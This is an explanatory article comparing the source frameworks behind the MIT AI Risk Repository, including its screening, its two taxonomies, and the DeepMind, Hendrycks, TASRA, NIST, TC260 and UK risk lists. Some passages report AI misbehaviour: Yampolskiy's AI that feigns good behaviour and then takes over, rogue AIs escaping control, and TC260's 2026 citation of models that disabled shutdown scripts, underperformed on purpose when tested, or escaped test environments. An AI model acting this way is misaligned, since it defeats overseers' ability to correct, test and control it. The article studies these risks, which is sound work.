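# The source frameworks of the MIT AI Risk Repository and how they compare

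## The repository and the documents it draws on

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of the risks that earlier publications have attributed to artificial intelligence (AI). In recent years universities, companies, governments and standards bodies have published dozens of lists of AI risks, from biased hiring software to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Each list has its own headings, and a word such as "privacy" can cover different things in different lists. The repository brings the lists together, records each risk with a quotation and page number, and classifies it under two schemes. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues first described the project in *The AI Risk Repository*, a preprint of August 2024. The March 2026 version of their paper covers 1,725 risk entries from 74 source frameworks.

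A source framework is a document the team took material from. A risk entry is a category or subcategory of risk copied from one of these documents. The database therefore has many more entries than distinct risks. For example, if thirty documents each have a heading for privacy, it holds at least thirty entries on privacy.

MIT FutureTech runs the repository with researchers at the University of Queensland. FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that works on the technology and economics behind advances in computing. The repository is part of a wider project that, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, also catalogs AI incidents, laws and countermeasures. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the work behind the paper.

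The database has had four versions, whose dates and approximate sizes come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Version | Date | Source frameworks added | Total | Risk entries added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 |

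The rounded additions sum to roughly 1,870, more than the 1,725 in the paper, so they are only a guide to the pace of growth. They also show that the documents vary widely in length, since the first 43 averaged about 18 entries each and the nine added in April 2025 averaged about 67. Any percentage of entries therefore gives more weight to a few documents with long lists.

Version 4 still appears to be the latest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative planned an update for every quarter of 2025 (*Repository Updates*, 2024) but released only two. The totals on its repository page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, were unchanged in June 2026, and in August the initiative's guide to its website for AI systems listed no later update.

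### Choosing the documents

Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol in April 2024 and searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, along with seven preprint servers. A record had to contain a term for AI, one of the words "framework," "taxonomy" or "review," and one of "risk," "harm" or "hazard." The search found 17,288 records.

Two authors screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. This lets reviewers stop before the end. They met three of their four conditions for stopping, but not the requirement that four key papers had all appeared. One was still several thousand records down the queue, which the authors attributed to a bug. They switched to a different learning model, which brought up the missing paper within two records, and stopped after 50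 irrelevant records in a row. The team then read 91 documents in full.

Of the 43 documents in the first version, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and nine from experts the team consulted, some of whom had written documents already in the set. All 31 documents added later came from recommendations. The team accepted 22 of the 44 suggestions it received between May 2024 and March 2025, and nine of the 78 it received from then until December 2025.

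By a tally of the origins listed in the paper's supplement, 21 of the 74 source frameworks came from the systematic search and 40 from recommendations. The difference matters most for government and company documents, which academic databases cover poorly. None of the 15 documents that the supplement labels as reports came from the database search. Experts proposed 13, and the other two were found through references or citations. Whether the repository includes a regulator's framework has therefore depended largely on whether someone proposed it.

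To be eligible, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks rather than only discuss existing ones. The team also excluded book chapters, theses and commentaries, as well as documents about a single location, industry, category of risk or tool. These rules leave out, for example, detailed taxonomies of the risks of AI in medical diagnosis or of the ways an algorithm can be unfair. After registering the protocol, the team added the rule against single categories of risk and another against documents about the sources of risk in general or procedures for assessing it.

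The team seems to have applied these rules loosely. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a 2022 paper by Steimers and Schneider, is in the set and was even one of the four key papers in the screening. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report deals only with risks from several AI systems interacting, and Coghlan and Parker's 2023 article only with harm to animals. The strangest inclusion is a test report from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a model that predicts credit risk. The coders found nothing in that report or in a 2024 article by Sharma that they could place in either taxonomy, so in practice the analysis draws on 72 documents.

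### What the set contains

The supplement lists the 74 documents as 25 preprints, 25 journal articles, 15 reports, eight conference papers and one website. Slattery and colleagues write that most appeared as preprints or conference papers, but only 33 are labelled that way. The total rises to 41, a majority, if one also counts eight "journal articles" that the supplement identifies by a preprint number, which is probably the better reading. Much of the material has not gone through a journal's review.

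The documents are also recent. By the repository's count, 93% date from after 2020, and the earliest of the other five is from 2016. The corresponding authors work mainly in the United States (22 documents), the United Kingdom (14), China (11) and Germany (8). Universities account for 40 documents and industry for 15, and most of the rest come from governments, international bodies and nonprofit organizations. Google DeepMind accounts for six, more than any other institution. Because of the language rule, the Chinese share represents only what Chinese institutions have published in English.

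The lists rest on less evidence than their number suggests. Of the 74 documents, 32 do not explain in any detail how they arrived at their categories. Another 20 are narrative reviews of earlier literature and seven are systematic reviews, so a risk can enter the database once from an original paper and again from each review that repeats it. Successive editions also count separately. The set includes both the 2024 and the 2025 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, and two versions of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Some of the agreement among the source frameworks therefore comes from documents repeating one another.

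The newest additions rely more on observation. Of the nine documents in version 4, one classifies 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another, from the American research organization MITRE, draws on 135 incidents with chatbots. Others extend the set to robots and to AI agents that carry out scientific experiments.

### Why there are two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues had hoped to fit everything into one scheme, but the source frameworks classify risks in different ways. Some sort risks by cause, meaning how, when or why they arise. Others sort by hazard or harm, such as discrimination, leaks of private data or pollution. A causal heading such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" has no counterpart in a list of hazards and harms, because the mistake could lead to almost any of the harms. Conversely, "misuse" or "noisy training data" is too narrow for a general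 account of causes. Slattery and colleagues therefore built a Causal Taxonomy and a Domain Taxonomy, and intended to give each risk entry a label from both.

They made both by best-fit framework synthesis, a method that Carroll, Booth and Cooper demonstrated in a 2011 review of health research. Reviewers pick the published framework that best suits their purpose and use it to code the material, assigning each item to a category according to written definitions. They look for themes among the items that don't fit, add, redefine or rearrange categories to include them, and then code again. They repeat these steps until the categories cover the relevant material.

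The method is faster than building categories from nothing. The AI Risk Repository acknowledges that the starting framework still influences the result, and that a different one could have led to a different scheme that fitted the same entries equally well. As a partial safeguard, the team coded each source as worded and tried not to guess at its intended meaning.

The Domain Taxonomy grew out of a Google DeepMind classification of risks from language models. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

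| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
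| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

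### From eight pathways to three variables

For the Causal Taxonomy, the team started from a short paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies how an AI system becomes dangerous, using a grid of two timings by four causes. Three of the causes are external to the system (someone's intent, someone's mistake, and the environment), and the fourth is the system modifying itself. The grid yields eight pathways, lettered a to h. The repository dates the paper to 2016, when it appeared at a conference workshop.

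| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | a: a programmer sabotages the software | b: a hacker reverses the system's objective, so that it maximizes cancer cases |
| By mistake | c: designers give it goals that conflict with human values | d: it misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | e: researchers extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | f: a cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps it friendly |
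| Independently | g: it improves itself and acquires goals of its own | h: it feigns good behavior for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy acknowledged that most problems would fit several cells. Harmful properties can enter both before and after deployment, and for a system that keeps improving itself, the line between the two stages is "very blurry." The paper's main argument is that deliberate design, the top row, is the most dangerous pathway and the hardest to defend against, because a person who sets out to build a malevolent system can include every other kind of flaw on purpose.

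Slattery and colleagues chose this grid because it was simple, comprehensive, adequately defined and, at the time, the fifth most cited document in their set. By November 2025 it had fallen to seventeenth. For coding, they first split "cause" into two variables, one for whether the source of the risk was internal or external to the system and one for whether the risk was intentional, unintentional or environmental. They left timing unchanged. Each variable also had levels for "both" and "unclear."

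Three rounds of revision followed. In the first, three authors coded a set of entries and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also looked like causes. They replaced it with "actor," whose levels were AI, human, and other or ambiguous. The last level covered unusual cases, such as a source framework that mentions aliens. They also moved "environmental" out of the intent variable, because coders used it only when a risk had no actor. After the second round, two authors cut every variable to three levels, two substantive ones and "other." In the third, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" treats tools as agents, when a gun used to kill someone, for example, is not an actor. The team changed the label to "entity" and tightened its definitions of intent. An expert also suggested recording each risk's severity and probability, which the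 authors left for future work.

The finished taxonomy has three variables:

- **Entity**: whether the source presents the risk as due to a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by something else or something ambiguous.
- **Intent**: whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected one (unintentional), or not clearly either.
- **Timing**: whether the risk occurs before deployment, after it, or at no single clear stage. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to begin when end users, and not only developers, use the product.

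Leaving out "other," this again gives eight combinations, but different ones. The team had translated Yampolskiy's "independently" as internal and unintentional, which left no cell for an AI system that does harm as the expected result of pursuing its own goal, even though pathway h describes such a system. The final scheme has that cell, and it contains about half of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals. The simplification also lost information about timing. The energy used to train and run a model spans both stages, but it gets the same timing code, "other," as an entry whose source doesn't indicate when the harm occurs. A quarter of all entries have that code.

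Slattery and colleagues place a person's use of a language model to write fake news for political gain on Yampolskiy's pathway b, on purpose and after deployment. Under the final definitions of the Causal Taxonomy, this case is human, intentional and post-deployment. In the Domain Taxonomy it belongs to domain 4, under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The false-information subdomain of domain 3, misinformation, covers only falsehoods that nobody intended. If the model had invented the same story in answer to an honest question, the codes would be AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and the entry would move to domain 3.

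The reader of the story might form the same false belief in either case. The entry's domain depends on intent, which the Causal Taxonomy already records, so the two schemes overlap here more than a division into causes and harms would suggest.

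## Research frameworks: harms from language models and catastrophic risks

The overlap comes from the classification on which Slattery and colleagues based the Domain Taxonomy. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London (now Google DeepMind), published three versions of that classification between 2021 and 2023. They too separated unintended falsehoods from deliberate disinformation.

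### DeepMind's taxonomy of harms from language models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues set out 21 risks of operating such models. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and wanted laboratories to have a structured list while there was still time to act on it.

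The paper explained how each group of risks arises, because the origin often suggests a remedy. If a model reveals phone numbers because its training text contains them, developers can remove them from the text, use training methods that limit what the model retains about any one person, or restrict who may use the model. The paper warned against addressing risks one at a time, since measures against toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups.

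*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) condenses the report into a conference paper, which is the version the repository adapted. Weidinger and colleagues collected risks in workshops at DeepMind and then searched the literature for gaps. They called a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if they expected it from experience with other language technologies.

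| Risk area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model reproduces unjust or toxic speech from its training text | Stereotypes; hate speech; exclusionary norms; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
| 2. Information hazards | The model leaks or correctly infers sensitive information | Leaks of private information | Correct inferences about private traits |
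| 3. Misinformation harms | The model gives false or poor information | False beliefs; material harm, as from bad medical or legal advice | None |
| 4. Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | Cheaper disinformation | Code for cyberattacks; fraud and scams; surveillance and censorship |
| 5. Human-computer interaction harms | Conversation deceives users or makes them vulnerable | Stereotypes in the design of assistants | Overreliance; extraction of private information; manipulation |
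| 6. Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Widely used applications benefit and harm groups unequally | Environmental damage | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access |

The evidence for the observed risks came mostly from published tests. OpenAI's GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Its predecessor, GPT-2, gave out real phone numbers and email addresses without malicious prompting. When medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, it replied, "I think you should." A study of five voice assistants sold in South Korea found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful.

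The explanation of misinformation is the most developed. Training teaches a model which statements are likely, and a likely statement may still be false. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are almost identical as strings of words. Training only on true sentences would not solve the problem, because the truth of a sentence such as "Obama is US president" depends on when someone says it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore thought larger models alone would probably not be enough, and pointed to models designed to look up and cite sources.

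The six areas are defined by different principles. The first three concern what a model's output contains, while malicious use depends on the user's purpose. Human-computer interaction covers systems that hold conversations, and the last area covers effects of widespread use. This mix suits a laboratory looking for places to intervene, but it makes some boundaries hard to draw. Harmful stereotypes appear under discrimination when they come from the training text and under human-computer interaction when they come from the product's design.

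Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out harms that occur before a model is in use, such as the working conditions of people who label training data. They also excluded risks tied to one application, such as a therapy chatbot, and risks of models that combine language with vision or robotics. They set aside superintelligence and capabilities they expected to be several years away, and referred readers to other work on those subjects.

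### Twenty risks or twenty-one

The abstracts of the 2021 and 2022 versions both refer to 21 risks. The 2021 report lists 21, but the 2022 paper has headings for only 20, ten observed and ten anticipated. Slattery and colleagues reproduce these 20.

A comparison of the headings shows that the 2022 version merged two of the earlier report's 21 risks into other entries and split a third in two, which leaves 20. The leak of secrets such as military plans is now part of the entry on leaks, and advice that leads users to unethical or illegal acts is part of the entry on material harm. The risk about exploiting users' trust became two, one about private information and one about manipulation. The "21" in the abstract is probably left over from the earlier report, and the repository's count is right.

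### What changed in 2023

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) widened the subject from language models to generative AI, which includes systems that produce images, audio and video. It also shifted the emphasis from listing risks to measuring them, and proposed three layers of evaluation.

The first layer tests what a system can do, the second studies people using it, and the third looks at its effects on society. For false medical advice, evaluators would measure how often a system gives it, then whether patients believe it and act on it, and finally whether its spread damages public health or trust in doctors. The paper adds the second and third layers on the grounds that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Its survey of existing evaluations found that most tested only the system itself, that several kinds of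 risk had few tests, and that few tests covered media other than text.

The 2023 version also covers some risks that the earlier versions had excluded. The repository's coders found pre-deployment risks in it but none in the other two. Slattery and colleagues cite it on the exploitation of low-paid data workers and on systems that resist human control. Unlike the earlier versions, it has entries in the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals.

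### From six areas to seven domains

Slattery and colleagues chose the 2022 taxonomy because it was one of the most comprehensive, its categories were common in other frameworks, and it had been revised over several publications. By November 2025, the 2021 report in the same series had 1,106 citations, more than any other document in the repository's set, and the 2022 paper had 668.

Alexander Saeri, one of the repository's authors, then coded the 777 risk entries collected by then in batches of 100, 100 and 577. The team revised the categories after each batch.

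| Stage | Top-level categories | Subcategories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy | 6 | 20 | Starting point |
| After the first 100 entries | 7 | 24 | New categories for system safety, security attacks, competition and governance failure; several old ones merged |
| After the second 100 | 7 | 22 | Labels broadened beyond language models; exclusion merged into discrimination; autonomous weapons no longer separate |
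| After the remaining 577 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities split from AI pursuing its own goals |
| Published version | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

The first batch led to the largest change. Many entries described AI systems that failed, escaped control or made decisions that could not be explained. None of DeepMind's six areas covered these risks, so the team added a seventh domain. It also put attacks on AI systems in the same domain as privacy, and added competition between developers and failures of governance to the socioeconomic domain. The team merged some risks that DeepMind had kept separate. Disinformation and surveillance became one subdomain, and leaking and inferring private information became another.

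The last split separates what a system can do from what it does. A model that can deceive people may never do so, or may do so only because a criminal tells it to. Slattery and colleagues therefore put dangerous capabilities in a separate subdomain and kept "AI pursuing its own goals" for systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users.

The record of these changes has gaps. It describes AI welfare as an addition after the second batch, but the list made after the first batch already contains "AI sentience and rights." It does not explain the removal of autonomous weapons, which the final definitions place under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm because humans usually decide to use them. It also omits the addition of multi-agent risks, which must have come later than the other changes because the definition relies on Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report.

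In the current database, the seventh domain holds 26% of the coded entries, more than any other. Security attacks, competition and governance failure account for another 12%, so nearly two in five coded entries belong to categories that the starting framework lacked. This is partly because DeepMind deliberately excluded distant capabilities. But many of these entries concern ordinary technical failures, such as a system breaking down on unfamiliar data, which the "best fit" framework covered poorly even though it suited social harms.

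The scheme has since stayed fairly stable. The team has coded most of some 950 further entries and added only one subdomain. This is weaker evidence for the scheme than it seems, because coders put each entry in the single most relevant category and the totals don't show which entries fit poorly. One person also did the coding that produced the categories, although co-authors reviewed the results. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify the entries the same way.

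The revision also omits DeepMind's distinction between observed and anticipated risks, so a documented leak of phone numbers can now have the same code as a prediction that models might someday infer military secrets.

### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers the distant dangers that the DeepMind paper sets aside. It was written at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It discusses events that could devastate very large numbers of people, with special attention to existential risks, from which humanity could not recover. These include extinction and permanent dystopia. The paper treats smaller harms mainly as early examples of something that could escalate.

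*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts risks by source because its purpose is to help prevent catastrophes, and people can intervene at the source. Each of its four sources has a different kind of cause, and these match the four causes in Yampolskiy's grid.

| Source | What goes wrong | Kind of cause | Yampolskiy's cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon | Intentional | On purpose |
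| AI race | Competition drives companies or states to deploy unsafe systems | Environmental or structural | Environment |
| Organizational risks | Complex systems and the organizations that build them produce accidents | Accidental | By mistake |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems that pursue goals of their own | Internal | Independently |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes different remedies for each source of risk. Against malicious use, it favors restricting access to the most dangerous systems and holding developers legally liable. To address an AI race, it proposes safety regulation and international coordination, since a company or state that slows down alone may lose. For organizational risks, it recommends practices from other hazardous industries, such as internal audits and a culture in which staff report problems. For rogue AIs, it recommends more research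 on control and advises against using AI in the riskiest settings until that research succeeds.

The military AI race is an example of what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a structural cause. If two rival states both believe that AI reacts faster than human commanders, each might automate its defenses for fear that the other will do so first and gain an advantage, even though neither wants to hand over decisions about retaliation. One system could then mistake a malfunction for an attack and strike back. The other state's system would respond in kind, and the exchange could become a war before anyone could step in. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war," after the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes.

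Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the war in this story to the race, because competition removed the people who might have caught the sensor's error. Nobody planned the war, and neither system needed goals of its own. An investigator could instead call it an accident and blame the faulty sensor. A better sensor would make that error less likely, but both states would still be under the same pressure.

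The sources of risk can also combine. A company in a race may neglect its safety practices and then fail to notice that it is losing control of a system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses such connections, so its four headings are better read as places to intervene than as separate kinds of disaster.

The causes in the two papers correspond, but Yampolskiy asked how an AI system becomes dangerous, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ask how a catastrophe comes about, and a system that works as designed can cause one. The largest change is in the meaning of "environment," which for Yampolskiy meant events such as a cosmic ray striking a computer and in the later paper means the pressures on the people who build and buy AI. The later meaning is much more useful for policy.

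The Causal Taxonomy has no equivalent. Even its abandoned "environmental" code would not fit, because it was for risks without an actor and a race has several. Coders attributed 65% of the entries on competitive dynamics to humans, and coded 40% as intentional and 45% as unintentional. Both codes for intent are reasonable, since competitors choose to hurry but don't intend the disaster, but neither records that the cause lies in the relation between the competitors.

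Organizational risks are harder to find in the Domain Taxonomy, which has no subdomain for accidents caused by how a developer runs its organization.

### Who is accountable

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, classify AI risks by who should be held accountable for a disaster, a question Hendrycks and colleagues do not address systematically. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI," covers "societal-scale" risks, meaning harms to society as a whole, up to human extinction.

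TASRA uses a decision tree so that its categories cover every case, with each question dividing all the cases that remain. The first question is whether the harmful technology had a unified group of creators. If it did not, the case is classified as diffused responsibility and there are no further questions. If it did, the next questions are, in order, whether the creators expected a large effect on society, whether they foresaw the harm, and whether they intended it. Intended harm is then divided according to whether criminals or a state caused it.

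| Type | Creators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Many, with nobody accountable for the whole | Automated companies together use up resources that people need |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Did not expect a large effect | A leak from a laboratory, or a surprisingly addictive product |
| 3. Worse than expected | Expected a large effect but not the harm | A popular product causes problems that it solves only for its own users |
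| 4. Willful indifference | Foresaw the harm and allowed it | Pollution or misinformation as a side effect of profit |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals who intended harm | Terrorism |
| 6. State weaponization | A state that intended harm | AI weapons in a war |

Diffusion of responsibility is the most original of the six. Critch and Russell illustrate it with their "production web" story. Companies adopt AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions, and the companies that follow the advice outcompete the rest. Over time the tools take over management, and automated companies trade mostly with one another. People find it increasingly hard to understand what these companies do or to stop them. Eventually industry depletes resources that humans need but machines do not, such as drinking water.

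Every tool in this story may do what its owner asked, no criminal is involved, and each product could pass a safety test on its own. The story is the best argument for classifying risks by accountability, because someone looking only for bad people or faulty machines would miss the danger. It also implies that making each system safe is not enough if nobody is responsible for how the systems work together.

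The production web resembles the AI race in that competition drives both, but the two schemes treat rogue AI differently. TASRA has no type for a system that acts on its own goals. If a laboratory loses control of an experimental model that it thought harmless, TASRA classifies the case as "bigger than expected." If a company releases a model to transform the economy and the model turns against its users, the case is "worse than expected." The model may behave the same way in both cases, but the classification depends on what its makers expected. Classifying cases this way keeps attention on people who can change their conduct, but it leaves technical research on controlling AI without a single heading.

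Classifying a harm with the tree also requires knowing what people had in mind. The choice between "worse than expected" and willful indifference depends on whether a company foresaw the harm, which outsiders may learn only from internal documents, if at all. A later classification, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points to a different limit. TASRA does not take into account whether humans cause the catastrophe or how many are involved, and it does not treat the death of all humans as a separate case.

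TASRA was one of the four key papers in the repository's screening, and Slattery and colleagues cite it as an example of a causal framework. The coders still had to assign each of its risks to a domain, and some of the assignments are odd. Laboratory leaks and addictive products appear under lack of capability or robustness, although an addictive product is in one sense too effective. Pollution and misinformation that a company knowingly allows appear under competitive dynamics. The Causal Taxonomy preserves more of TASRA's idea because it separates intended harms from unintended ones. But it uses the same code for a human cause whether the harm comes from a single company, a whole industry or a state.

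## Government and industry frameworks

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Critch and Russell, wanted to explain how AI could cause a disaster, whereas governments and companies usually list risks because someone has to act on them. A list may be meant to guide organizations, provide a common basis for international talks, comply with the law or test a product. Its purpose affects which risks it includes and how finely it divides them.

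### Guidance for American organizations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. In July 2024 it added a companion on generative AI, known as AI 600-1, under an executive order from President Biden. The companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines 12 risks in about ten pages, followed by about 35 pages of actions organizations can take against them.

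| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data |
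| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance on AI, emotional attachment to it, or undue aversion to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
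| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse images of children; intimate images of adults without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable data and components from outside suppliers |

NIST included a risk only if generative AI created it or made it worse and there was empirical evidence for it. It left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, which probably explains why its list has no entry for an AI system that escapes human control.

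The entry on weapons fits the evidence rule only loosely. NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did, and it acknowledged that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. Later events support the decision to include them anyway, and show that a list based on current evidence can go out of date within a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

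NIST named each of the 12 risks after its outcome, its object or its source, so "environmental impacts" is a harm, while "value chain" is a place where problems enter a product. This mix matters little to a company that wants to give each heading to a department, but more to anyone comparing lists. The information security heading, for example, covers both criminals who use AI to attack computers and criminals who attack AI systems. The Domain Taxonomy puts the first group under malicious use and the second under privacy and security, so a coder who treats the heading as one risk entry has to leave out one of the groups.

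In a footnote, NIST suggested that organizations could sort the 12 risks into technical failures, human misuse and effects on society. Data privacy falls into all three groups. Human-AI configuration, which includes trusting a chatbot too much, falls under misuse, although too much trust is not misuse in the ordinary sense.

The recommended actions are also narrower than the list of risks. Most concern the four subjects that the public working group advising NIST concentrated on: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents and ways to trace where content came from. Environmental damage, for example, is on the list, but an organization worried about it should expect less advice.

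The repository coded NIST's July 2024 profile, which is still the current edition and was listed on the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page in June 2026. By then, NIST was revising its general 2023 framework and had published a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

### China's framework and its two revisions

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 inherent in the technology and 13 that arise from its application.

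| Class | Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Outputs nobody can explain; bias; invented facts |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Illegal collection; poisoned training data |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors; interrupted supplies of chips |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content; leaks by careless staff; cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | 3 | Accidents; crime; weapons |
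| Application | Cognitive | 2 | "Information cocoons"; propaganda campaigns |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination; disruption of the social order; loss of control |

The division is meant to help people choose a remedy. For inherent risks, TC260 recommends measures such as keeping sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. For risks in application, it recommends limiting what a service can do and tracing what people ultimately use it for, to prevent uses such as making weapons. But many problems begin in the model and cause harm in use. Discrimination appears three times, as a flaw in algorithms, a kind of harmful content and an ethical risk, so one hazard can produce several risk entries from the same document.

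The list also reflects the interests of the Chinese state. TC260 counts threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI content, and interference in other countries' internal affairs among its cognitive risks. Under supply chain security, it warns that certain countries may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. NIST's entry on the value chain instead covers components whose origin or quality a company cannot check. An American official and a Chinese official could agree that AI supply chains are a safety problem but disagree about American export controls, which the first would see as a safeguard and the second as a hazard.

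TC260 has revised the framework every September since.

| Edition | Classes of risk | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent; application | First edition, which the repository coded |
| 2.0 (2025) | Inherent; application; derivative | Effects on jobs and energy; risks of open models; five grades of severity |
| 3.0 (2026) | Inherent; application; derivative | AI agents; robots; effects of AI on cybersecurity |

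The "derivative" class of 2025 covers the wider consequences of large-scale adoption, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The new grades run from low to extremely serious and depend on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it.

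In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call the second edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from models that anyone can download. A flaw in such a model can pass to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread.

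TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) responds to the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials, tamper with its tools or corrupt its memory. An agent might also break into another computer system on its own initiative to complete a legitimate task. The framework lists risks from robots separately. Robots that misread their surroundings can injure people, and one robot's failure can spread through a group working together.

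TC260's treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024 it was one item at the end of the ethical risks, described as a future possibility in which AI might become self-aware and try to seize power. The 2026 edition also lists unwanted behavior among the flaws of models themselves. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose after recognizing a test, or escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 still puts a complete escape from human control in the derivative class, but it now treats much of the earlier ethical concern as a technical defect that developers are supposed to look for.

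The repository does not include the second edition, which had been out for more than two months when the repository was last updated in December 2025. Anyone who uses it to learn what Chinese experts consider risky will find those experts' views from 2024.

No edition of the framework is legally binding. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use the third edition as a benchmark. There is a precedent for this, as TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first edition within four months of its release. Ten days after the second edition, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster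 than the United States would.

They also conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, even though TC260 publishes an English translation. TC260 released the second edition at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings the following week. They caution against inferring priorities from the length of the list, because the main motive for China's binding AI rules has so far been control of politically sensitive content.

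### A common basis for international talks

Two of the 74 source frameworks are British government papers from 2023, the year it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Capabilities and Risks from frontier AI* was a discussion paper for the summit. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* built its scenarios around five uncertainties, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists as capability, ownership and access, safety, the level and distribution of use, and geopolitics.

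A scenario shows how circumstances combine. For example, a very capable system may be tolerable if a few careful organizations control it but alarming if anyone can run it. The repository lists each risk separately, so it can record the dangers in a scenario but not the combination of circumstances that makes them serious.

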